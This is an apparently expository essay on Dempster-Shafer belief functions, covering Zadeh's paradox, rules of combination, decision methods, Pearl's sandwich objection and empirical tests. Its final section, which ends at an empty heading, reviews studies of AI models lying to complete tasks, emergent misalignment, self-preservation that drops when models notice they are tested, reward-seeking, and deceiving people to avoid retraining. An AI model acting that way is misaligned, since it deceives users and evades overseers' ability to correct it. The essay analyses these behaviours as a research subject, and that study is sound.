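For an ordinary probability distribution, the number for answer i is the sum of min(pᵢ, pⱼ) over all answers j. The numbers for Zadeh's first doctor are therefore 1 for meningitis, 0 for concussion and 0.02 for the tumour, and those for the second are 0, 1 and 0.02. Taking the smaller number for each disease gives 0.02 for the tumour and 0 for the others. The method treats the remaining 0.98 as conflict and assigns it to the empty set, so the tumour has a mass of 0.02. Normalizing would again give the tumour a mass of 1.

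Taking the larger number for each disease gives 1, 1 and 0.02, which converts back to about 0.497 for meningitis, 0.497 for concussion and 0.007 for the tumour. Whether the paradox appears therefore depends on the choice of operation. Zhou and colleagues recommend the first kind of operation when all the sources are reliable and the second when only one needs to be. Users of this new mathematics still have to answer the question that Haenni raised about Zadeh's doctors.

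### From assumptions to a rule

In *A protocol for selecting a rule of combination*, El-Mahassni (2019) offers a short procedure for combining reports from computer-security sensors. El-Mahassni recommends Smets's rule if the list of possible attacks may be incomplete. If the list is complete but at least one sensor is unreliable, the recommendation is the disjunctive rule, which El-Mahassni calls Dubois and Prade's. If the list is complete and all the sensors are reliable, the recommendation is Yager's rule when the reports conflict and Dempster's when they don't.

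Beginning with the assumptions is a good idea, but the procedure's last step is wrong. Without conflict, Dempster's rule and Yager's give the same result, so the procedure never uses Dempster's rule where it would make a difference. Conflict between reliable sources can also be informative. In the Bayesian version of Zadeh's example, two laboratory findings together established a tumour. With their normalized likelihoods as masses, the conflict K is 0.9999, and Yager's rule would assign almost all the mass to the whole frame instead of to the tumour. The procedure also has no check for whether the sensors share evidence.

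A guide that takes account of these points might look like this:

| What the analyst is prepared to assume | Rule |
|---|---|
| The sources are distinct and reliable, and the frame is complete | Dempster's rule |
| The sources are distinct and reliable, but an answer may be missing | Smets's rule, or Dempster's rule with "other" added to the sets it could explain |
| Each source fails at a roughly known rate and is then uninformative | discount each source, then Dempster's rule |
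| At least one source is right, and nobody knows which | disjunctive rule |
| Compatible reports are both right, and otherwise one of them is | Dubois and Prade's hybrid |
| A conflict makes the conflicting evidence worthless | Yager's rule, with all reports combined at once |
| The sources are reliable but share an unknown amount of evidence | cautious rule |
| Exactly one source is right, each with the same chance | plain average of the masses |

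The table omits Murphy's rule and PCR6 because it is hard to name an assumption that would make their numbers correct. They may still be practical compromises in an automatic system if trials on similar data support them.

An analyst who can't decide between two rows should calculate both. For Zadeh's doctors, a tumour is unlikely under the rows for known failure rates, one reliable source and the plain average, so a hospital could act on that result without settling the rest. The hospital needs another examination to find out which doctor was wrong, and therefore whether the patient has meningitis or concussion.

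## Turning combined masses into a decision

A combined mass function measures how strongly the evidence supports each set of answers, but not how harmful a mistake would be. A hospital may treat a patient for meningitis on fairly weak evidence because missing it could be fatal. Even when the harm from each mistake is known, it may be impossible to calculate a treatment's expected harm. If most of the mass is on "meningitis or concussion", the expected harm depends on how that mass divides between the two diagnoses, which the evidence doesn't determine.

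Shafer's 1976 book gave no method for making decisions. *Decision Analysis Using Belief Functions* (Strat, 1990) argues that no theory can recommend an action without an extra assumption when information is insufficient. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) reviews the main methods and finds that they all reduce to ordinary expected utility when each mass is assigned to a single answer. The methods differ in what they assume about mass assigned to sets of several answers.

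### Converting masses into probabilities

Smets's method splits each set's mass equally among its members. The result is the pignistic probability, from the Latin word for a bet:

BetP(x) = Σ m(A) / |A|, over all sets A that contain x

The mechanic who heard grinding put 0.3 on the motor, 0.6 on {motor, seal} and 0.1 on the whole frame of three faults. The motor's pignistic probability is therefore 0.3 + 0.6/2 + 0.1/3 = 0.633. The seal gets 0.333 and the wiring 0.033.

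For Zadeh's doctors, Dubois and Prade's rule put 0.9801 on "meningitis or concussion", 0.0099 on each of the other two pairs and 0.0001 on the tumour. Splitting each mass equally among its diagnoses gives 0.495 for meningitis, 0.495 for concussion and 0.01 for the tumour, which are the averages of the two doctors' original numbers. The same happens whenever both sources put all their mass on single answers, so in those cases an analyst who plans to use this rule with pignistic probabilities could average the opinions instead.

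Yager's rule put 0.9999 on the whole frame and 0.0001 on the tumour, so the pignistic probabilities are about one third for each diagnosis, with the tumour very slightly ahead. Both doctors thought a tumour unlikely, but Yager's rule discarded that agreement and the conversion can't recover it.

The plausibility transformation instead divides each single answer's plausibility by the sum of those plausibilities. The mechanic's plausibilities of 1, 0.7 and 0.1 become 0.556, 0.389 and 0.056. Converting two reports and then combining them by Dempster's rule gives the same probabilities as combining them and then converting the result. If a second, independent mechanic makes the same report, the motor gets 0.667 in either order. Its pignistic probability is 0.753 if the analyst combines first and 0.781 if she converts first.

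Denœux knows of no argument for basing decisions on the plausibility transformation. Pearl's result about priors suggests one, since plausibilities act as likelihoods and the transformation gives the Bayesian answer for a uniform prior. But people who turned to belief functions to avoid uniform priors will not be persuaded by this argument.

Smets had a more direct argument for equal splitting. If a coin toss will decide which of two mass functions applies, the probabilities used for decisions should be the average of the probabilities obtained from each mass function separately. The pignistic transformation meets this requirement, and Smets argued that anyone who accepts expected utility must accept the requirement too. Denœux thinks this argument needs re-examination.

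### Lower and upper expected loss

Another approach leaves the masses on their sets and calculates the best and worst cases. For each set, take the smallest loss that an action could bring if the truth lies in that set, multiply it by the set's mass, and add up the results. This is the lower expected loss. Using the largest loss in each set gives the upper expected loss:

lower loss of action a = Σ m(A) × (smallest loss from a within A)

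upper loss of action a = Σ m(A) × (largest loss from a within A)

Suppose the hospital has three possible treatments, with these invented losses:

| Treatment | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| for concussion only | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| for meningitis only | 10 | 50 | 80 |
| for both | 35 | 35 | 80 |

Using the Dubois and Prade masses, the upper expected loss of treating for meningitis only is 0.9801 × 50 + 0.0099 × 80 + 0.0099 × 80 + 0.0001 × 80 = 50.6. The other values follow in the same way:

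| Treatment | Lower expected loss | Pignistic expected loss | Upper expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| for concussion only | **0.8** | 50.3 | 99.8 |
| for meningitis only | 10.4 | **30.5** | 50.6 |
| for both | 35.0 | 35.5 | **35.9** |

The lowest number in each column is in bold and marks the recommended treatment, which is different in each column even though the masses and losses are the same.

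A decision-maker can also weight the two bounds by a degree of caution, c, between 0 and 1:

c × upper loss + (1 − c) × lower loss

This is a version of the Hurwicz criterion. In this example, the hospital should treat for concussion alone if c is below 0.16, for meningitis alone if c is between 0.16 and 0.63, and for both if c is higher. Strat suggested reading c as the decision-maker's probability that the ambiguity will resolve unfavourably. *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same criterion for voters who are unsure how others will vote.

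The choice of combination rule still matters. With Yager's masses, treating for meningitis only and treating for both have the same upper expected loss, 80. The worst case is now a tumour, for which every treatment does equally badly, so a fully cautious hospital has no reason to prefer either option.

### Hidden choices

The pignistic method doesn't use c, but its recommendation can depend on how the analyst lists the answers. Suppose the hospital divides concussion into two kinds, from a fall and from a blow, which have the same losses under every treatment. Most of the mass now lies on a set of three answers, two of which are concussions. The pignistic expected loss becomes 33.8 for treating concussion only, 37.0 for meningitis only and 35.4 for both. The recommendation switches from treating meningitis to treating concussion, although nobody has learned anything new about the patient.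 The lower and upper expected losses don't change.

Smets answered that the decision-maker must choose a "betting frame" before calculating. Denœux replies that it isn't always clear how to choose one. He also reports Wilson's result that, across all the ways of subdividing the answers, the pignistic expectation ranges between the lower and upper expectations. Choosing a frame can therefore have the same effect as choosing c.

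The decision theorist Jean-Yves Jaffray proposed that a decision-maker should like one set of outcomes at least as much as another if its best and worst members are at least as good as the other's. Only the best and worst outcomes in a set can then matter, however many others lie between them, which rules out the pignistic method. The principle leads to the weighted rule, although Jaffray allowed c to vary with the outcomes. It is reasonable when nobody knows how a set's mass divides among its members. Someone who knows even roughly how common the diseases are should use that knowledge, which neither equal splitting nor a fixed c does.

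Li and colleagues avoid equal splitting by scoring each answer as its belief plus part of the gap between its belief and its plausibility. They discount wide gaps to prevent overly optimistic decisions. With the Dubois and Prade masses, however, meningitis and concussion score 0 because their gaps are the widest, while the tumour scores about 0.02. The tumour therefore ranks first, even though both doctors nearly ruled it out.

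### Gathering more evidence

The hospital can also postpone treatment and do a test. Suppose the test always identifies the disease and adds a loss of 5 from delay and discomfort. The hospital then gives the best treatment, so the total loss is 15 for meningitis, 5 for concussion and 85 for a tumour. Testing has a lower expected loss of 5.1, a pignistic expected loss of 10.8 and an upper expected loss of 16.4.

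Testing is now the best option for any c above about 0.05. It would still be best under both the pignistic and upper-loss rules if it cost 24 instead of 5. Only a very optimistic hospital would skip the test, because a hospital that assumes all ambiguity will resolve favourably has little reason to seek more information.

A hospital that can't settle on c can still eliminate some options. Testing has smaller lower and upper losses than treating for meningitis only or for both, so it is better than either at every value of c. The hospital still has to choose c to compare testing with treating for concussion only, because testing has the larger lower loss. A stricter criterion, which Denœux credits to Peter Walley, eliminates an option only if another does better under every possible division of the masses. It doesn't eliminate treating for meningitis only, because testing adds 5 to the loss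 if all the mass on "meningitis or concussion" belongs to meningitis.

A real test can be wrong, so the hospital also has to consider how each possible result would change its beliefs. Pearl found a problem in this step.

### Pearl's sandwich

In Pearl's example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich. She will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter doesn't know, so he tosses a fair coin to choose. Mary offers to tell Paul what the sandwich is, but Paul doesn't care, because he has a 50 per cent chance of winning whichever it is.

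A belief-function analysis puts mass 0.5 on "Peter guesses ham" and 0.5 on "Peter guesses turkey". Neither guess guarantees a win while the sandwich is unknown, so Paul's belief that he will win is 0 and the plausibility is 1. If Paul learns that the sandwich is ham, a guess of ham guarantees a win, so his belief rises to 0.5. The same happens if he learns that it is turkey.

This violates what Pearl calls the sandwich principle. If two opposite assumptions lead to two degrees of belief, the belief held without either assumption should lie between them. The example contains no conflict, so normalization doesn't cause the violation, and handling conflict differently would not prevent it. Pearl attributes the problem to the fact that belief measures the probability that the evidence proves a claim, not the probability that the claim is true.

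The problem matters when people act on belief alone. Suppose someone offers Paul $300 for his claim to the prize. If he values the claim at his belief times $1,000, it is worth nothing to him, so he sells. If he knew which kind of sandwich it was, he would value the claim at $500 and refuse, whichever kind it was. This breaks the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage made famous. It holds that someone who would choose the same action after every possible outcome of an experiment should choose it without running the experiment. Paul would also pay for Mary's answer, even though it cannot improve his chances. Pearl warns that such a person will waste money on useless information.

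The weighted rule has the same difficulty unless c = 0.5. The claim is worth $1,000 × (1 − c) before Mary answers and $500 afterwards, so a cautious Paul (c > 0.5) would pay to hear the answer, and an optimistic Paul (c < 0.5) would pay not to hear it.

### Smets's reply

Smets separates belief from betting. Paul's belief in winning is 0 at what Smets calls the credal level. When Paul has to act, he uses the pignistic probability, which is 0.5 both before and after Mary answers, so he doesn't sell for $300 or pay for her answer.

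This solves the sandwich example, but it means accepting that belief alone should not guide action. Smets must also still defend the belief of 0 as meaningful. In one of his examples, there are three possible killers, each of whom independently chooses a gun with probability 0.2 and a knife otherwise. Nobody knows how the actual killer is selected. The belief that the killer will use a gun is 0.2³ = 0.008, because a gun is certain only if all three choose one. Smets justifies this figure by imagining that someone who loves knives selects the killer after seeing the weapons. In his *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, Pearl asks what happens if the killer is known to have been selected before the weapons. The answer should then be 0.2, and Pearl doubts that Smets's theory can express this knowledge. The pignistic probability is 0.248 if the frame lists only the two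 weapons, and 0.2 if it also lists which killer was selected. Either number is a better guide to action than 0.008, but the result again depends on the frame.

Pignistic probabilities don't always obey the sure-thing principle, however. In the three prisoners puzzle, Art's probability of dying starts at one third and rises to one half whichever other prisoner the guard names as safe. All the mass is on single answers, so the pignistic probability equals the belief and doesn't prevent the violation. Smets accepts the rise as reasonable. Pearl objects that if 1,000 guards, each unaware of the others, all named Carl, people would start to suspect that Bob would die, but the calculation would still give Art and Bob one half each. This objection is convincing because it shows that the calculation omits evidence about how the guards choose their answers.

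### Shafer's reply

Shafer doubts that the sandwich principle holds in general. The principle compares beliefs after learning a fact with beliefs after learning its opposite, and he thinks such comparisons have a clear meaning only when a protocol specifies what a person may learn. He concedes that if a probability model guarantees that a person will learn one or the other, and belief will rise either way, "it seems odd that it should not be up already". Mary's offer is close to this situation, so his general doubt is a weak reply to her example.

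Shafer also rejects the assumption that a rational person must have the same price for buying and selling any given bet. He asks whether it is incoherent to refuse to gamble at all. This is a fair objection to using bets to define belief, but a hospital can't avoid deciding, since leaving the patient untreated is also a decision.

His own theory of decisions, which he wrote in 1982 and published in 2016, is constructive. People don't have ready-made probabilities and utilities waiting for someone to elicit them, so they have to construct them. Shafer thinks this is especially hard for utilities, because the value of an outcome depends on what happens later. The value of a new car, for instance, depends on whether its owner stays healthy enough to drive. He therefore proposes that people choose goals and give each one a weight. As Denœux presents the theory, an action earns a goal's weight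 to the extent that the evidence shows it will achieve the goal, and loses it to the extent that the evidence shows it will not. Apart from a constant, this gives:

score of an action = Σ weight of goal × (Bel(goal achieved) + Pl(goal achieved))

Suppose the hospital gives a weight of 3 to leaving no meningitis untreated and 1 to avoiding unnecessary meningitis drugs. With the Dubois and Prade masses, treating for concussion only scores 3 × (0.01 + 1) + 1 × (1 + 1) = 5.03. Treating for meningitis only scores 3 × (1 + 1) + 1 × (0 + 0.99) = 6.99, so it is the better choice.

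The score also handles the sandwich example. Paul's belief and plausibility of winning are 0 and 1 before Mary answers and 0.5 and 0.5 afterwards. Both pairs sum to 1, so the value of his claim doesn't change. For Art, whose goal is to survive, the sum falls from 4/3 to 1 whichever prisoner the guard names. The score can't prevent this, so Shafer has to rule out the combination on the grounds that the guard's answer is biased. He thereby concedes that a user of Dempster's rule must know something about how the information was selected. The score also still involves a choice about caution, because it counts belief and plausibility equally when there is a single goal, which fixes c at 0.5.

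## How the rules have performed on real data

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test combination rules on data with known answers, which Zadeh's example lacks. Few of them isolate the effect of the rule, because the methods they compare usually also differ in weights, training or whether they can abstain.

### When the rule can change the answer

Dempster's, Smets's and Yager's rules differ only in how they treat the conflict K. If an analyst multiplies all the masses before moving any conflict, then picks the answer with the highest pignistic probability, the three rules always give the same answer, so a test that only counts correct answers can't distinguish them. This is because rescaling the masses or splitting K equally among the answers doesn't change which answer ranks first.

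He and colleagues tested the rules on iris flowers, using two programs that had only the species Versicolor in common. As in Zadeh's example, the combined programs chose the shared option under both Dempster's and Yager's rules. They called every flower a Versicolor, which was right for 33.3 per cent of them. Smets's rule did not identify any Setosa or Virginica either. Enlarging the frame to all three species raised the accuracy to 93.3 per cent in the best version, which recognised 80 per cent of the Virginica flowers. The assumption behind that method looked doubtful for Virginica, but it did limited harm here.

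Other rules can give different answers, as can Yager's rule when it combines reports one at a time. The differences are often small. Li and colleagues reported results for four rules (Dempster's, Yager's, Dubois and Prade's, and Murphy's) on six benchmark datasets. The gap between the best and worst of these rules ranged from 1.7 to 5.2 points, and on all but one dataset it was smaller than the spread of scores for Dempster's rule. XGBoost, a standard classifier that doesn't use belief functions, did about as well as the four rules. Li and colleagues' own method scored highest on all six datasets, but it also weights sources by past performance. Its largest lead, 28 points over the best of the four rules, came with a spread of ±40.5.

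*Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* (2026) compares combination rules on robots' maps, which divide a floor into cells that are either occupied or free. In simulation, Yager's rule was 0.025 per cent more accurate than Dempster's, but its boundaries were 24 to 31 per cent less sharp. Dempster's rule did worse than a Bayesian method. Forcing Dempster's rule to keep some mass on the whole frame closed only 6.9 per cent of the accuracy gap between the two and more than doubled the sharpness gap.

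### The effect of weights and training

In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026) compared Dempster's rule with majority voting on crowd workers' judgements of whether videos were authentic or manipulated. They used 48 videos from each of two collections, AV-Deepfake1M and the Trusted Media Challenge (TMC), and paid ten workers to judge each video. In the majority vote, ties counted as authentic. For Dempster's rule, they based the mass of each judgement on the worker's accuracy on other videos and assigned the remaining mass to the whole frame.

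| Collection | Method | Manipulated videos caught, of 36 | False alarms, of 12 | Correct, of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Deepfake1M | majority vote | 10 | 1 | 21 |
| AV-Deepfake1M | Dempster's rule with weights | 13 | 3 | 22 |
| TMC | majority vote | 20 | 1 | 31 |
| TMC | Dempster's rule with weights | 24 | 2 | 34 |

Accuracy rose from 0.438 to 0.458 on the first collection and from 0.646 to 0.708 on the second, but neither gain was statistically significant. Labeling every video as manipulated would have given an accuracy of 0.75 (36 of 48 videos) on each collection, higher than either method achieved.

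The gains also can't come from Dempster's rule itself. With two possible answers, the rule favours the side whose workers have the smaller product of doubts, where a worker's doubt is the mass left on the whole frame. If every worker puts a mass of 0.6 on their answer, six votes give a product of 0.4⁶ ≈ 0.004 and four votes give 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.026, so the six win. Equal weights therefore reproduce the majority vote. Any difference must come from unequal weights, which an ordinary weighted vote could also use. Each worker judged only four videos, so each weight rested on three other answers.

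Soprano and colleagues did not score high-conflict videos separately. They point out that no way of combining judgements can recover the manipulations that most workers miss. On AV-Deepfake1M, workers judged manipulated videos to be authentic 54.7 per cent of the time.

Usama and Jung (2026) compare several rules in *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition*. One of their networks uses sound and transcripts to classify the emotion in 5,531 recorded utterances. They prefer Dempster's rule to Yager's because they think normalization penalizes contradictory inputs more strictly. They report an accuracy of 84.3 per cent for Dempster's rule, 83.6 for PCR5, 82.4 for Murphy's rule and 82.1 for Yager's, and say that every rule received the same masses.

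Dempster's and Yager's rules were probably given different masses. With only two sources, the two rules must choose the same emotion for each utterance if their input masses are identical, so they could not differ by 2.2 points. The average conflict K also differs, at 0.126 for Dempster's rule and 0.182 for Yager's, although K depends only on the input masses. Usama and Jung also trained the network with Dempster's rule, which could favour that rule in any later comparison.

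Their other results help separate the causes. A network that outputs ordinary probabilities and combines its inputs by attention, a common neural-network technique, reached 80.3 per cent. Switching to masses raised this to 82.1, and replacing attention with Dempster's rule raised it to 82.8. An extra training term, which penalizes low conflict on utterances the network gets wrong, raised it to 84.3. On these figures, Dempster's rule contributed 0.7 points of the 4-point gain. The comparison of rules pools all the utterances, so it doesn't show whether the choice of rule matters more when sound and transcript conflict.

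### Permission not to answer

The choice of rule can matter more when a system may decline to answer, because the rules leave different amounts of mass on the whole frame. *EvidentialRAG* retrieves five passages for each question, uses a small language model to turn them into masses on candidate answers, and combines the masses. If the mass on the whole frame is below 0.35, a larger model answers directly. From 0.35 up to 0.65, the larger model explains that the sources disagree, and at 0.65 or above it declines to give a definite answer.

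The system's own rule moves a share λ of the conflict to the whole frame and scales up the masses on single answers to fill the remainder. Suppose two passages each put 0.8 on a different answer and 0.2 on the whole frame, so that K is 0.64:

| Rule | Mass on each answer | Whole frame | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.444 | 0.111 | answers directly |
| λ = 0.6, the default | 0.288 | 0.424 | explains the disagreement |
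| λ = 1, as in Yager's rule | 0.160 | 0.680 | declines |

Under Dempster's rule the two answers are exactly tied, but the system still answers directly because it checks only the mass on the whole frame. Checking K as well would have prevented the direct answer without any change to the rule.

The researchers scored high-conflict cases separately by comparing the rules on questions with unreliable or contradictory documents. They measured how often a response contained an unsupported or contradicted claim. The rate was 45.6 per cent with Dempster's rule, 34.8 per cent with λ = 0.6 and 35.2 per cent with λ = 1. Corrective RAG, a rival system without belief functions, had a rate of 45.3 per cent, so the system using Dempster's rule had no advantage over it.

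This is the best evidence in these studies that the choice of rule matters, but two other results are puzzling. With λ = 0, the whole frame always gets less mass than under Dempster's rule, so the system should answer directly at least as often, yet its error rate was lower, at 42.1 per cent. Raising the two thresholds cut abstentions from 39.2 to 28.4 per cent of questions, and the error rate fell from 34.8 to 32.1 per cent when it should have risen. So greater caution can't fully explain the improvement.

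Allowing the system to hold back an answer mattered more than the combination rule. Removing the three-way choice of response raised the error rate to 54.1 per cent. The full system gave exactly the right answer to 53.8 per cent of ordinary questions from the same benchmark, compared with 54.1 per cent for Corrective RAG.

### Conflict as a warning sign

K may be more useful for finding errors than for choosing answers. Usama and Jung found 80.2 per cent of the network's errors by reviewing the 20 per cent of utterances with the highest conflict. Without the training term that ties conflict to errors, they found 71.2 per cent, still more than the 58.3 per cent they found by sorting by entropy, a standard measure of how spread out the probabilities are. For 300 utterances, K also correlated at 0.57 with people's ratings of how far the voice and the words disagreed.

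*Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for conflict inside individual models that answer questions about images. Near the output, each internal feature counts for or against each possible next word. Huang and colleagues turn these contributions into masses, combine the support and the opposition separately, and measure the conflict between the two. They also calculate a measure of ignorance, which is high when there is little evidence against the candidate words.

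Both measures were tested on four models. The scores below give the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen bad response above a good one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Type of failure | Conflict | Ignorance | Best rival measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| describing things that are not in the image | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.742 |
| harmful responses to "jailbreak" attacks | 0.757 | 0.665 | 0.752 |
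| errors on deliberately altered images | 0.836 | 0.861 | 0.717 |
| errors on unfamiliar kinds of image | 0.894 | 0.948 | 0.694 |

Almost all the advantage comes from the altered and unfamiliar images. The results support measuring conflict and ignorance separately, since ignorance works better on unfamiliar images and conflict on invented objects. They don't show that Dempster's rule is the best way to calculate either, because the comparison was with other measures of uncertainty, not other combination rules.

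### Panels of language-model judges

Developers often ask several language models to judge a claim and take the majority verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines panels of three judges on claims whose correct label is "conflicting evidence". In 27 cases a panel wrongly took a side, even though the judges could have chosen a neutral verdict. In 14 of these, all three judges made the same mistake. In the other 13, two judges outvoted a third that had not taken a side.

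Dempster's rule would not have corrected the result in the 13 cases. If the third judge's verdict becomes mass on "conflicting evidence" and all the judges have equal weights, the majority wins, as with the deepfake videos. If the verdict becomes mass on the whole frame, it has no effect. A rule that moves conflict to the whole frame could at least flag the split when the verdict is mass on "conflicting evidence", but no rule can flag the 14 cases in which the judges agreed.

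Shared errors also reduce the amount of independent evidence a panel provides. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that nine judges are worth only about two independent ones. *LLM-based Corroborating and Refuting Evidence Retrieval for Scientific Claim Verification* (2025) applies Dempster's rule to one model's answers to many prompts about the same claim. Those answers aren't distinct evidence, because they share the model's errors.

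### Networks that output their own masses

Usama and Jung's network is an example of evidential deep learning, in which a network learns to output masses itself. It outputs an amount of evidence eₖ for each of n possible answers. Answer k gets a mass of eₖ/S and the whole frame gets n/S, where S is n plus the total evidence. If the network outputs evidence of 8 for one of four emotions and 0 for the others, that emotion gets a mass of 8/12 = 0.667 and the whole frame gets 4/12 = 0.333.

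Some mass always remains on the whole frame, which counteracts Zadeh's paradox. Usama and Jung cap the total evidence at 1,000. If each of Zadeh's doctors were a network at that cap, with 990 units for that doctor's preferred diagnosis and 10 for the tumour, Dempster's rule would give the tumour a mass of only 0.026.

Critics doubt that n/S measures real ignorance. Training data contain the correct answers, but not how unsure a network should be about them. Suppose that in cases of a certain kind, one of two answers is right 70 per cent of the time, and the network has learned this frequency. The main part of Usama and Jung's training loss then averages

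loss = 0.42 × [1 + 1 / (S + 1)]

The loss is 0.458 when S is 10 and 0.424 when S is 100, and it keeps falling as S grows. Training therefore pushes the network to output evidence without limit, however few examples it was trained on. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which applies the method to clicks on search results, cites proofs that the distributions that minimize such losses put all their probability on a single point, which would leave no ignorance.

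In practice, developers stop training early or add a penalty that favours ignorance. This prevents the collapse, but the size of the penalty then partly determines the mass on the whole frame. Doubling the penalty makes a network's output express more ignorance even when the training data are the same.

The usual reply, which *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* adopts, is to treat the output as a useful proxy for uncertainty rather than an exact measure. Other researchers are still working on the foundations. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) recasts the method in Bayesian terms, and *Can we trust our models?* (2026) studies whether these uncertainty estimates are calibrated.

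When Usama and Jung added heavy noise to the sound, their network assigned more mass to ignorance and kept an accuracy of 71.2 per cent, while a network using attention fell to 45.3 per cent. Their network also scored 71.2 per cent with the sound removed, so it seems to have learned to disregard a ruined input. This is some evidence that the network assigns more mass to ignorance when an input is unreliable, but it doesn't show that a mass of 0.3 means the same thing in two different situations.

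*EvidentialRAG* avoids the training-loss problem because it gets its evidence scores by prompting a language model. On 100 passages, those scores correlated at 0.84 with human rankings of the evidence. Again, this checks only the order of the scores, not the amount of ignorance they imply.

### Tasks without known answers

All these methods needed known answers at some stage. Soprano and colleagues used them to calculate the workers' weights, and *EvidentialRAG* used them to choose λ and the thresholds. Usama and Jung needed them to train the network and to measure how many errors K could detect.

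Borrowing settings from a similar task is risky. Soprano and colleagues used the same procedure on two collections of deepfakes, and majority voting classified 21 of 48 videos correctly in one and 31 in the other. Without the correct labels, they could not have known which collection's results were worse than chance.

One alternative is to estimate reliability without labels, as *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) proposes for groups of language models. Such methods have to rely on patterns in the models' answers, such as which models agree, so a majority that shares an error can look reliable.

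Conflict can still help to decide which cases to examine first, since that doesn't require trusting the combined answer. In emotion recognition, selecting cases by their conflict, K, put 80 per cent of the errors in front of a reviewer, but the reviewer still has to be able to recognise them.

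## Whether goal tests of AI systems meet the assumptions

A goal test puts an AI system in a situation and treats its behaviour as evidence about what it is trying to achieve. For example, a tester might give a model a job it can finish only by lying, and record how often it lies. Researchers know the correct answer in advance only for models they have deliberately trained to pursue a particular goal. Different tests of one model sometimes disagree sharply, so a method for combining conflicting evidence could help. However, Dempster's rule needs a complete list of mutually exclusive answers, distinct evidence and reliable sources, and current goal tests rarely provide any of these.

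### Tests that disagree

Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, asked language models to advise a household on how much extra tax to pay for cleaner water. In one format, the model voted yes or no on a policy with a stated annual tax. In the other, an open question, it named the highest tax worth paying. Claude Haiku 4.5's median answers to the open question ranged from $575 to $1,650 a year, yet it voted yes at $3,000 in every draw. The household earned $100,000 in the open question and $75,000 in the vote, which makes the mismatch worse, because a poorer household should pay less.

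Haiku voted yes in all 600 draws of the first round, at every tax from $20 to $3,000, so its vote at $3,000 would probably look the same whether its valuation was $600 or $6,000. A result that is equally likely under every answer supports none of them, so the vote's mass belongs on the whole frame. This removes the almost total conflict that an analyst would find by taking both results at face value. Alexander and Kling mention a bias towards "yes" as a possible cause, which they plan to check by swapping the order of the options. The open answers are unstable too, since they were 2.8 times as large when Haiku reasoned before naming a figure.

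This survey only roughly resembles a goal test, because the model was advising on someone else's money. Newer models may also do better. At $3,000, Claude Sonnet 5 never voted yes and GPT-5.6 Terra did so 8 per cent of the time, although neither was asked the open question.

A second disagreement concerns alignment directly. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure computer code. Such narrow training can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they scored the models' responses to provocative prompts, their choices between harmless and harmful intentions, and their descriptions of themselves.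 These are the averages over the three sizes, where 0 is harmless and 1 is harmful:

| Training | Responses | Stated intentions | Self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| wrong trivia, then correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

After retraining on trivia, the models chose harmless intentions and described themselves as mostly harmless, but still gave many harmful responses. This gap came mainly from the two smaller models, since the full-size model's response score fell to 0.18. The scoring may also explain part of the gap, because Vaugrante and colleagues kept only the most harmful of ten responses to each prompt. The response score therefore measures a model near its worst, while the other two scores measure its average. A model that usually prefers to avoid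 harm could still cause it one time in ten, and all three scores would then be accurate.

Results can also change when a model recognises that it is being tested. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers altered the internal activity of Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B to make it more aware of being evaluated. Its self-preservation rate fell from 56.7 to 39.9 per cent. Altering the activity in the opposite direction hardly changed the rate, perhaps because the model already showed few signs of awareness. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of only 12.7 per cent, but it showed signs of awareness in 42.6 per cent of cases. The researchers could not run the same experiment on Haiku, so they could not tell whether it has little tendency to preserve itself or hides the tendency when it notices a test.

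### Goals that overlap, vary or are missing

To combine such results, an analyst needs a frame. A simple one might contain three answers: the model pursues what its developers intend, high scores, or something else. These answers don't exclude one another, because a model can try to help its user and to score well at the same time. The analyst would have to list the combinations separately, as with a pump whose motor and seal can both fail.

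The list of possible answers can grow quickly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) trained eight open models on thirteen datasets that cause emergent misalignment. It tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, using 3,202 test items. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment differed greatly in which behaviours had increased, so "misaligned" is too coarse an answer for many purposes. But if each of the eight behaviours can be present or absent, there are 256 combinations, and a frame of 256 answers has about 10⁷⁷ subsets. Asking about one behaviour at a time is more practical, although a behaviour isn't the same as a goal. A model might deceive people to please them or to avoid retraining.

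A model's goals may also depend on the setting. A model could follow simple habits in ordinary conversation but work out what will earn a high score in coding tasks that resemble its training. A chat test and a coding test could then give opposite results and both be right. Dempster's rule would mishandle these results because, as *Every pooling rule has its world* makes explicit, it discards the case in which both tests have decisive evidence. The analyst should keep the settings apart, as with reports about two different pumps. The test results still don't show which setting the model's future work will resemble.

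The true goal may be missing from the analyst's list of candidate goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who takes reward-seeking seriously should also consider several similar motivations that are at least about as plausible. A classic reward-seeker wants a high score on the present task, and a model that wants something slightly different may behave the same way in most tests but pose different risks. Training may also have damaged the model's abilities, so that its bad answers reflect no goal at all. Domingues and colleagues measure capability and coherence separately for this reason. An analyst who leaves out this possibility will treat incompetence as evidence of bad intentions.

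### Separating two goals that look alike

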